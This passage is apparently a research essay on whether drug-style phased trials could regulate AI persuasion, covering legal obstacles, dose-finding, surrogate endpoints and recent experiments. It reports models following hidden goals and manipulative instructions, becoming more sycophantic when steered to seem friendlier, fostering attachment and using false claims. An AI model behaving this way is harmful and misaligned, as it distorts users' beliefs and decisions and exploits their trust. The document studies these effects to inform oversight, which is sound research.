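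The argument comes from AI Now Institute's memo *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, which grew out of a discussion among experts on the FDA, the drug industry and AI, including former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists. The memo notes that they did not always agree. The institute wants compulsory documentation for the underlying models, including their training data. It suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide for these models than drug approval, because financial regulators already deal with risks that spread through a system.

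This argument applies well to persuasion. If a pension company wants to use a chatbot to advise its customers, the regulator knows who the customers are and what the chatbot is for, and can compare the chatbot with the company's existing website. The endpoint could be the share of customers who move their savings into a fund that is worse for them. No such endpoint exists for a model that also writes code and plans holidays. Google DeepMind's experiments also support the argument, since King reports that a model's success at manipulation in one domain did not predict its success in another.

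AI Now also separates the users of an AI system from its subjects. If a debt collector buys a chatbot to negotiate with people who owe money, the collector is the user and the debtors are the subjects. The collector may be happy with a chatbot that frightens debtors into paying money they need for rent. A product trial can recruit people like the debtors and measure how the chatbot affects them.

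A supporter of phased trials would object that reviewing only specialised applications misses the many people who use the general model directly, such as someone who asks a chatbot app about a pension, a rash and an election on the same afternoon. It would also miss a fraudster who connects a model to a fake investment site, since he won't apply for approval. A trial of the general model could test a few subjects where manipulation would be harmful, as the illustrative protocol does with politics, health and money, without needing a complete list of harms.

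Recruitment is also a problem. If 1,000 products each needed a trial with 3,000 people, their makers would have to find three million participants. Testing the shared model first could reduce that number, although the domain results limit how much one test can substitute for another.

AI Now is closer to the supporters than its scepticism about base models suggests. It takes no position on whether there should be a new agency, but it thinks regulators may have the most power when approving products before sale. It also credits the FDA with making companies produce knowledge about drugs that they otherwise would not have. The disagreement is mostly about the point at which to require approval, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal would have required it at both points.

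### The cost of waiting

A gate is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds what it costs. In symbols, that means

qH > bT + C

where H is the harm the model would do through manipulation if released without a gate, q is the share of that harm the gate prevents, b is the benefit lost for each month of delay, T is the number of months and C is the cost of the trials. Critics argue that the left side is small and the right side large.

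Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* focuses on the harm caused by delay. The public blames the FDA when an approved drug hurts people, but hardly anyone blames it for patients who die waiting, so the agency has reason to be too cautious. The article's main example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. Delaying a general-purpose model could do even more harm, because it would hold up every use at once, from reading medical scans to finding flaws in software. Requiring approval before release would also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and a long wait, over start-ups and university laboratories.

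According to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash dates from 19 May 2026. If the illustrative protocol had begun that day, it would have ended in late October. By then, Google had published cards for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon.

Simon gives a reason to think H is small. Researchers pay participants to talk with a chatbot, so their experiments skip what a political campaign or a fraudster finds hardest, which is getting people's attention. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Saving between a quarter and a half matters to a campaign but would hardly transform an election. Field studies are needed to test whether results from paid experiments carry over to ordinary life.

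Supporters of trials have a good answer on b. People can still use the old model while a new one is on trial, so the loss is the difference between the two models, not the value of AI as a whole. That difference may be small for a minor upgrade, but it could be large for a model that is much better at medicine, and supporters would then need a quicker route. The developer could release the model for programming and other work where persuasion matters less while the trials continue, but would have to keep people from using it for anything else.

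Their narrower answer to Simon is that attention is scarce for a campaign that has to find its audience, but a person who asks a chatbot where to put their savings is already paying attention. Simon's argument is therefore a stronger reason to lower estimates of harm from propaganda than from bad advice.

The critics are at least partly right that requiring trials would favor large companies. If each of the 10,000 volunteers in the long trial received $50, the payments alone would come to $500,000. That is a small expense for a company that trains frontier models but a large one for a university laboratory. A regulator could exempt models with few users, but it would then miss a small developer whose model suddenly became popular.

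### Licensing a tool that produces speech

Even a gate that passed the cost test might be unlawful in the United States. A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens, and American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment. Out of Control argues that a drug-style approval process for tools that generate speech closely resembles a prior restraint. The AI Now Institute lists First Amendment challenges to premarket rules among its open questions, and notes that a gate tied to the sale of a product may be legally safer than one tied to marketing, which triggers FDA regulation of drugs.

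The First Amendment objection is stronger against a persuasion test than against a cybersecurity test. A regulator that blocks a model for being too persuasive does so because the model's words change people's minds, and changing minds is one of the main things the First Amendment protects. Blocking a model because it can break into computers is a response to what it does to machines.

The burden of proof is a further legal problem for phased trials. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a state could require films to be submitted for review only if the censor had to prove that a film was unprotected speech, decide within a short, fixed time and obtain a prompt court ruling. Supporters of phased trials want nearly the opposite, with developers proving over several months that their models are safe. If courts applied the same rules to chatbots,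 a requirement to pass these trials before release would be very unlikely to survive in that form.

Courts may not apply First Amendment protections to chatbot output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The Constitution also protects commercial speech less than political speech, and it does not protect misleading commercial claims at all, so the government can ban them. A pre-release trial requirement that covered only sales and financial advice would therefore be more likely to survive in court, but it would leave out politics, the subject of some of the largest persuasion experiments.

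### What European law requires

The European Union has gone further than the United States without requiring approval. The ban on manipulation in Article 5 of its AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". Intent isn't necessary, because the ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those that aim to. The ban also requires significant harm, which must come from a decision the person would not otherwise have taken. The clause on vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

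A randomised trial could help prove one of these conditions by showing how many people made a decision they would not otherwise have made. It usually can't show which people, so it would be stronger evidence against a system than for any one victim's claim.

Makers of general-purpose models have had further duties since 2 August 2025. The Next Web (2026) lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Their makers must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the models and reduce the risks they find. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Google has not disclosed whether its Flash models exceed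 the computing threshold.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way to meet these duties. It names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, uses the same four categories in an example framework for developers. Google signed the Code, but Meta refused. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in April, but signed the Code a few months later and so agreed to assess manipulation for the European market.

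Signatories report their assessment to the Commission's AI Office, normally before they put a model on the market. They set their own risk limits, and the Code doesn't require a trial with human participants. They don't need permission to release a model, although the Commission can later restrict or recall it. The European system is therefore closer to Google's practice than to the FDA's, except that a public authority reads the results.

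### The facts in dispute

Values account for part of the disagreement, such as how much free speech or delay is worth. Much of the rest depends on facts that experiments could settle:

- **Does more persuasive pressure produce a steadily larger effect?** Google's alert threshold depends on this as much as phased trials do.
- **Do changed ratings and small donations predict costly decisions?** A developer's own limit needs this as much as a regulator's.
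- **How much of the effect remains when people aren't paid to listen?** Simon's argument depends on the answer being small.
- **How common is serious harm, and could a trial of practical size detect it?** If it is too rare, the case for rules on use and monitoring becomes stronger.
- **Can a company recognise manipulation in its records after release?** OpenAI's approach needs this to be true.
- **Does a result for one model apply to its next version and to the products built on it?** If it doesn't, AI Now is right to look at products, and Google's reuse of an earlier assessment is risky.

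## Can persuasion be given in measured doses?

To find a dose, drug researchers need an amount they can raise in known steps and a reaction they can recognise in a few patients. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that researchers can vary a chatbot's behaviour in fairly even steps. But no reaction to persuasion is clear enough to recognise in one person, so the usual rules for raising a drug dose don't work for chatbots.

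### How phase I finds a dose

Cancer researchers have traditionally used phase I to find the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose with an acceptable risk of serious side effects. They count dose-limiting toxicities, which are harms serious enough to disrupt a patient's usual activities and need treatment. According to *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials*, the target is typically a dose at which 20 to 33% of patients have a dose-limiting toxicity. This rate is high because other treatments have already failed these patients, and because researchers expected older chemotherapy drugs to work better at more toxic doses.

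Most of these trials have used the 3+3 rule. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, describe its steps:

1. Three patients receive the starting dose, at least a week apart.
2. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients receive the next dose up.
3. If two or three of them have one, the trial stops.
4. If exactly one has, three more patients receive the same dose. The dose goes up if none of the new patients has a toxicity, and otherwise the trial stops.

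The maximum tolerated dose is then either the dose at which the trial stopped or the one below it. The steps get proportionally smaller as the dose rises. In a common scheme, the second dose is double the first, and later increases are 67%, 50%, 40% and then 33% each time. A drug that started at 10 mg would go to 20, 33, 50, 70 and 93 mg.

The rule is easy to follow without a statistician, and 96.7% of phase I cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008 used it. But Jaki and colleagues advise against it because each decision is based on only three to six patients. If one of three patients has a toxicity, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8% to 90.6%.

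The best-known alternative is the continual reassessment method. Before the trial, researchers draw a curve of their estimated risk of toxicity at each dose. They update the whole curve as results come in and give the next patients the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target, such as 25%. A toxicity at 50 mg therefore also changes the estimates for 33 and 70 mg. In a comparison that Jaki and colleagues cite, designs of this kind treated 55% of patients at the best dose, compared with 35% under the 3+3 rule. Both methods normally assume that a higher dose is at least as toxic as a lower one.

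### Why one changed mind is not a toxicity

If a patient's white blood cell count collapses a week after the first dose of chemotherapy, the drug is the likely cause. The cause is less clear when a participant moves a slider by 15 points after talking with a chatbot, because they may have answered differently the second time for no particular reason.

To see what this does to the 3+3 rule, suppose ratings on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, and people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.8. (A correlation of 1 would mean the first rating predicted the second perfectly.) The change between the two ratings then has a standard deviation of about 16 points, even if the conversation has no effect. Researchers who counted any move of 15 points or more towards the model's position as a toxicity would find one in about 17% of people after a neutral chat.

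With that background rate, the 3+3 rule would stop the trial at a harmless dose 23% of the time. It would stop at a dose that moved people by 2 points on average 30% of the time, so it would barely distinguish the two. A trial of five doses with no effect would have a 73% chance of stopping at one of them. The continual reassessment method would use the data better, but without a control group it would still count the background rate as an effect of the conversation.

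FDA's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994) recommends a parallel study when a drug's effect is delayed, persistent or irreversible. Researchers randomly assign each patient to one of several fixed doses and compare the groups. Raising the dose in the same patient works for blood pressure, which responds quickly and returns to its old level when the drug stops. But a persuasive conversation can't be undone, so a person's response to a second, stronger one would include any remaining effect of the first.

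Cancer researchers are moving the same way. Many newer cancer drugs act on a specific molecular target, and FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) warns that the maximum tolerated dose of these drugs "may never be reached", or that a lower dose may work about as well, so it recommends randomised comparisons of several doses. Such a comparison for persuasion would need far more people than a normal phase I trial.

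### How many people each dose needs

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and d is the smallest difference between two groups that the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 2 points, n = 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 4, or 2,450 people per group.

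Asking for a rating before the conversation as well as after it reduces the number of people needed, because researchers can then adjust for each person's starting view. If the trial would otherwise need n people and the correlation between the two ratings is r, it needs n × (1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier is 0.36, which reduces 2,450 people to about 880.

| Smallest difference to detect | No first rating | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
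|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9,800 per group | 7,350 | 3,530 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 1,840 | 880 |
| 5 points | 390 | 290 | 140 |
| 10 points | 98 | 74 | 35 |

The assumed spread is realistic. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a model argued against conspiracy theories that people believed, and participants' ratings after the standard conversation had a standard deviation of 24.6 points. The correlation of 0.8 is less certain. It would probably be lower in a study like this, which kept only people who rated the theory at 50 or above, because the first rating predicts the second less well when everyone starts near the same place.

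Under the assumptions above, comparing two groups of 1,000 people would give a confidence interval of about ±1.3 points. As another check, Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had about 1,000 conversations for each kind of human persuader and gave intervals of about ±1.5 points.

A trial with five doses and a control group would need about 5,300 people at 880 per group, or more if the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Paying them £12 an hour for 20 minutes would cost about £21,000. Sample size is a bigger problem for the small early groups in the illustrative protocol. Even at a correlation of 0.8, two groups of 20 could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more, which is roughly the full effect of a frontier model compared with a neutral chat. Groups this small could still reveal obvious distress, but not whether one dose persuades people more than the next.

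### A dial for friendliness

An instruction to be "more persuasive" is a poor unit of dose, because one model may follow it more strongly than another and a user may get the model to stop following it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to a measured dose, though it varied relationship-seeking rather than persuasion. A relationship-seeking model behaves like a friend. It jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had its own experiences and shows interest in the user.

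A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to one layer's output to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. Kirk and colleagues computed theirs from about 16,000 pairs of friendly and distant replies, so that adding it made friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. They made five variants of Llama 3.1 70B, a model with downloadable weights, by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1 before adding it. A negative multiplier subtracts the vector, and 0 leaves the model unchanged.

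In a calibration study with 297 people, the model's perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with the steering multiplier, while its answers stayed about as coherent. The setting was also hard to override. When simulated users asked a model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, models given only written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

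Raising the dose also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. As the multiplier rose from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%. Some of the effects on people may therefore come from sycophancy.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up for a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks. About 400 talked with each variant. Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. People were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so differences between the two could partly reflect who signed up.

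More friendliness made the model more appealing only up to a point. Averaged over the month, people rated the variants with positive multipliers 7.4 points more engaging than those with negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. But they liked the model most at +0.5 and less at +1. Attachment and the wish for future AI companionship also peaked at moderate settings. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their model at +0.28, which is nearer to +0.5 than to either end of the multiplier range.

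Over the month, the models' appeal fell while people's attachment to them grew. The friendlier models were 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People's sadness that the week's conversations were over rose by about 2 points a week across all variants, and faster with the friendlier models. Much of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have continued.

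Attachment rose while liking fell in 23% of participants, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency. They estimated that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked with a friendly model instead of a distant one. The classification depends on the direction of each person's trend, however slight, so it is not a diagnosis. The friendlier models did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

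A single-session trial would have missed much of this. After a month of conversations, the friendlier models raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points, but a single session had no detectable effect on that intention a month later. A dose trial therefore has to vary exposure as well as strength. The FDA gives similar advice for drugs, because a response may depend on the total amount taken over time and patients may become tolerant.

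We don't know whether persuasion follows the same curve. People may tire of a model that acts too much like a friend but still believe what it tells them about a tax. Participants also had weekly conversations about moral dilemmas and giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, but Kirk and colleagues kept those results for a separate paper.

### Information as the dose

The amount of information in a conversation could be a more direct measure of the dose of persuasion. Researchers can count the claims a model makes and compare people and models on the same scale.

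The best evidence for it comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with human persuaders, which covered 18,978 conversations in all. The shifts below are relative to a neutral chat.

| Persuaders | Experience and preparation | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each (median), a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
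| 87 selected online workers | The best performers in a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of issues, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After using it, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their average persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which was too little to rule out chance.

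The researchers then restricted the AI's message length and reply speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. In the restricted version, the AI averaged 55 words and waited 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The conversations had almost as many turns as before, so people leaving sooner does not explain the drop.

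This is close to a dose experiment, because software randomly assigned people to the fast or the slow AI. The fast AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slow one, and moved people 4.2 points further. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, so false claims seem to add to the dose too.

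Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the effect against the logarithm of the number of claims. On that scale, the 4.2-point gain from 12 claims to 37 works out to about 2.6 points per doubling. Researchers would then have to multiply the dose at each step, for example 10, 20 and 40 claims, and would need about 520 people per group to tell neighbouring doses apart at a correlation of 0.8. This is a rough estimate. The restriction changed length and speed together, so researchers can't separate the effect of the number of claims from the effect of the time people had to think about them. The 13 groups also differed in other ways, such as the model used.

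Costello and colleagues found less support for counting claims. In one version of their experiment, they told the model to be as brief as possible but still persuasive. It used 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about 18 claims instead of 26, but belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 after the longer conversation. The difference could be due to chance, since its 95% interval ran from 1.5 points in favour of the longer conversation to 6.9 in favour of the shorter one. The doubling rule predicts that the shorter conversation should reduce belief by about 1.5 points less, which is only just inside that interval. The experiment counts against the rule but doesn't refute it, because with about 130 people per group it could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points.

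The same experiment does show that information matters. When the model had to persuade people without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In a second experiment, a single tailored message kept an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Plausibly, people need some relevant evidence, but the most relevant points produce most of the effect. If so, two conversations with 20 claims each could be very different doses, because a claim that answers someone's doubt persuades them more than one they already knew.

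Information also works differently on actions than on opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions, with names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The second of two experiments compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

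A drug can also have different effects at 10 mg and 50 mg, but its dose is measured in milligrams whatever the effect. In the petition experiments, the same prompt was a high dose when measured by opinions and a low dose when measured by signatures. A trial that gradually raised the number of claims could therefore find a growing effect on opinions but no increase in the effect on behavior.

The right kind of information can still be associated with action. In the donation experiment with Save the Children, Hackenburg and colleagues told the model to explain concretely what a gift would achieve. They compared it with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The model outperformed the canvassers on both the share of people who gave and the size of the gifts. The researchers did not limit the speed or length of the model's responses, so the experiment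 doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the volume of information.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Chatbot users decide how much exposure they get, whereas patients, at least in principle, take the dose on the label. Users ask follow-up questions, ask for short answers, or come back every evening for a month. Even in the debater experiments, people could end the conversation after the second turn.

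This makes comparisons between heavy and light users misleading. The FDA describes the same problem in drug trials where doctors raise the dose until a patient improves. The patients who respond least end up on the highest dose, so the drug can appear to stop working at high doses when it hasn't. Similarly, if a chatbot keeps arguing until the user gives in, the longest conversations would appear to have the smallest effects. The opposite error is also possible if the people a chatbot influences most also return most often.

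Researchers can avoid both errors by randomising how much conversation they offer and comparing the full groups, including people who stop early. This measures the effect of offering a dose, which is useful for release decisions because a developer also controls only what it offers. It doesn't measure the effect on the heaviest users, whose exposure may be far greater than any trial offered.

A second problem is that a larger dose may not have a larger effect. If the effect peaks in the middle, as it did for relationship-seeking, a model can pass a trial of only its strongest version and still be more harmful at an ordinary setting. Developers are likely to test the strongest version because that seems cautious. Google DeepMind also found that more tactics often had no greater effect. The evidence on claims is more encouraging for dose trials. In the debater experiments, the effect kept rising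 up to 37 claims, though each additional claim added less. A parallel trial with several strengths would find a peak if one of its doses was near it. A 3+3 trial might stop before the peak, or continue past it and lead researchers to mistake the weaker reaction at the highest dose for a sign of safety.

Finally, persuasion has no maximum tolerated dose, because nobody has defined what reaction would count as too much. People may also tolerate harmful influence well. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, every conversation had a button for reporting harm, but participants used it only to report technical faults. 93% said they enjoyed the study. A phase I trial that relied on complaints would have cleared every dose, including the ones that left people most attached.

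A regulator could set a limit on the effect instead, as in the illustrative protocol, and look for the strongest dose that stays below it. Trials could show which doses move people by less than 5 points, for example, but they couldn't show that 5 is the right number. FDA accepts that different regulators may choose different doses of a drug from the same dose-response data, because they weigh the benefits and risks differently.

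## Do early measures predict later harm?

A 5-point limit on persuasion would rely on a surrogate endpoint, an early measure used in place of the later harm. Drug researchers use surrogate endpoints when they judge a treatment by a blood test or a heart trace instead of waiting to see who falls ill or dies. In one trial of heart drugs, the early measure wrongly suggested the drugs were helping, and patients died.

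### The heart-rhythm trial

Some people who survive a heart attack later have frequent extra heartbeats. In the 1980s, doctors knew that these patients were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. But nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives, according to *Preliminary report* (1989), which gave the first results of a trial designed to test this.

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), researchers randomly assigned patients whose extra heartbeats a drug could suppress to receive either the drug or a placebo. By the surrogate measure, suppression of extra beats, the treatment had already worked. But NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped giving both drugs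 early. Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo.

The extra heartbeats were a warning sign, but it was a mistake to assume that a drug that removed them would also remove the danger. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) explains that a surrogate must capture how a treatment changes the outcome, which is a much stronger requirement than being associated with the outcome. It also mentions bisphosphonates, drugs that make bones denser but raise the risk of an unusual type of fracture.

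Persuasion researchers could make the same mistake. People who strongly believe that a doctor is lying to them may be more likely to refuse treatment, but it doesn't follow that a model that raises this belief by 10 points will cause more refusals than one that raises it by 5. A model could also cause harm that no survey slider measures, for example by making someone too anxious to ask their family for advice.

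### Two tests of a surrogate

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a surrogate in 1989. As the review *Informed decision‐making* explains, testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid way to test whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists:

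1. The treatment changes the true outcome.
2. The treatment changes the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. Once researchers adjust for the surrogate, the treatment has no significant remaining effect on the outcome.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. In a persuasion trial, it would mean that two people with the same final rating ran the same risk of a bad investment, even if only one of them had talked with a manipulative model. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". A small trial can also appear to meet the condition because it may have too few participants to detect any effect of the model that the rating misses.

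Trial-level surrogacy is a different test that needs many trials. In each one, researchers compare the treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the true outcome. They summarise the match as R², the share of the variation in one effect across trials that the other accounts for. R² ranges from 0, where the early effect is useless as a linear predictor of the later one, to 1, where it predicts the later effect perfectly.

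*Correlation Between Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction, Mortality, and Quality of Life* examined whether heart attacks around the time of a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart predicted later deaths. Across 12 trials with 11,549 patients, R² was 0.72 for deaths from any cause (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.84), but only 0.31 for deaths from heart disease, which seem more closely related to the heart attacks. A good surrogate for one outcome can therefore be a poor one for a closely related outcome, and a dozen trials leave a lot of doubt about both.

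Schultzberg (2026) proves in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that a surrogate can pass either test and completely fail the other. Suppose several models persuade people to change their savings plans, and the models affect people's money only through those changes. Prentice's fourth condition then holds. But if half the models push people towards better plans and half towards worse ones, the size of the change in opinion does not predict the harm.

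Conversely, pushy models might raise both agreement and spending by similar amounts in every trial, even though the people who spend more are not the ones whose opinions changed. The shift in opinion would then predict spending across models without causing it. A regulator choosing between models needs trial-level surrogacy, because the decision depends on what the next model will do.

### Deciding from an early result

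Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, asked when a company can change an AI product based on automated tests, without a randomised experiment on its users. The outcomes are product metrics, such as whether a customer-service chatbot solves the customer's problem, not harms from persuasion. But a regulator would face the same question if it wanted to approve a model after the six-week tests in the illustrative protocol and skip the three-month trial.

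Call a change's true effect on the early test S and its true effect on the later outcome Y. The company observes only X, which is S plus measurement error. If it accepts a risk α of being wrong, say 10%, it follows this rule:

- Ship the change if P(Y ≤ 0 | X) ≤ α.
- Stop the change if P(Y > 0 | X) ≤ α.
- Otherwise, test it on users.

P(Y ≤ 0 | X) is the probability, given the early result, that the change fails to improve the outcome. The company estimates it from past changes for which it measured both effects. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the best guess at Y after an early result x is

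m(x) = μ_Y + [c / (a + e)] × (x − μ_S)

where μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects of past changes, a is the variance of S, c is the covariance of S and Y (how far they rise and fall together) and e is the variance of the measurement error. More error makes the fraction smaller, so the guess stays closer to the average past result. The variance that remains around the guess is

v = b − c² / (a + e)

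where b is the variance of Y. At a risk of 10%, the company ships the change if m(x) is at least 1.28 × √v.

In Schultzberg's worked example, a is 4, b is 0.09, e is 1 and the true R², which equals c²/(ab), is 0.6. Past changes improved the early test by an average of 0.5 points and the outcome by an average of 0.05. The company can ship any change that gains at least 2.94 points on the early test and stop any that loses at least 3.02. This rule settles 20% of cases, and the other 80% still need an experiment. With an R² of 0.9, the rule would settle 43% of cases, and with 0.3 only 3%.

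For manipulation, Y would be a harm, so a low early result would favour release and a high one would favour stopping the model. The regulator would replace 0 with the amount of extra harm it would accept. If the other numbers were similar, most models would still need the long trial, even with a fairly good surrogate.

Noise in past trials also makes a surrogate look worse than it is. If f is the variance of the error in measuring the outcome, the R² that researchers observe is about

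[a / (a + e)] × [b / (b + f)] × true R²

In the example, f is 0.09, so the observed R² is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.24. Researchers who saw 0.24 might reject a surrogate whose true R² was 0.6. They can correct for this by subtracting the known error variances before calculating R².

The correction doesn't make a bad surrogate predict the outcome. Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the corrected R² was 0.023. The rule for shipping a headline without an experiment required a gain of 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain was 100, so all 183 needed an experiment. Clarity may be the wrong quality to rate if the outcome is clicks. A count of crude manipulative tactics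 could also be precise and still fail to predict harm.

Pooling unlike trials can create the opposite error. Schultzberg describes two kinds of change, each with an R² of 0. If one kind has low average effects on both measures and the other has high average effects on both, pooling them can give an R² of 0.81. This could mislead a regulator who pooled trials about money with trials about health.

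The method also needs a long record of past changes. In simulations, the limit was that a rule could be wrong on 5% of the changes shipped under it. Of the rules based on 100 past changes, 20% exceeded that limit, compared with 6% of those based on 400. A record of 200 persuasion trials, each with two groups of 880 people, would need 352,000 participants, roughly four times as many as AISI recruited in two years. Researchers would also have to follow the participants long enough for any harm to appear.

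### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published a study that measured tactics, attitudes and small actions together, which makes it possible to test some of the links between them. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three topics and three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India.

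About a third of participants read one-sided cards. Another third talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The rest talked with a model that had the hidden goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. The percentages below come from the published counts.

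| Subject and outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy:** belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| **Finance:** preference strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Preference flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Asked to see a financial adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
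| Invested part of a bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| **Health:** preference strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Preference flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Asked to see a health adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Gave up part of a bonus for a supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to manipulate as when it was not, yet the two versions changed people about equally, with no significant difference on any of the four outcomes. The experiments could have missed a small difference; for strengthened beliefs, the gap was 1 point, with a confidence interval from about −4 to +6. Still, the frequency of tactics is a poor surrogate for these outcomes, since such a large increase came with no detectable change in them.

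The model had its largest effects in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details better than cards did. If so, some of the effect could be learning. Instructing the model to manipulate helped it strengthen existing preferences but made no clear difference to the other outcomes. Participants believed they were investing real money, an extra $1 or £1 that could double or halve.

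In health, the instruction mattered more. It raised the share of people who switched supplements from 41% to 55%. Without it, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference. This may be partly because the health cards contained reviews from an invented focus group and were more effective than the cards in the other subjects. But the cards can't explain the gap between the model with the instruction and the model without it. The team had validated its automatic judge only for public policy and didn't count tactics in the other subjects, so the study can't show whether more tactics caused that gap.

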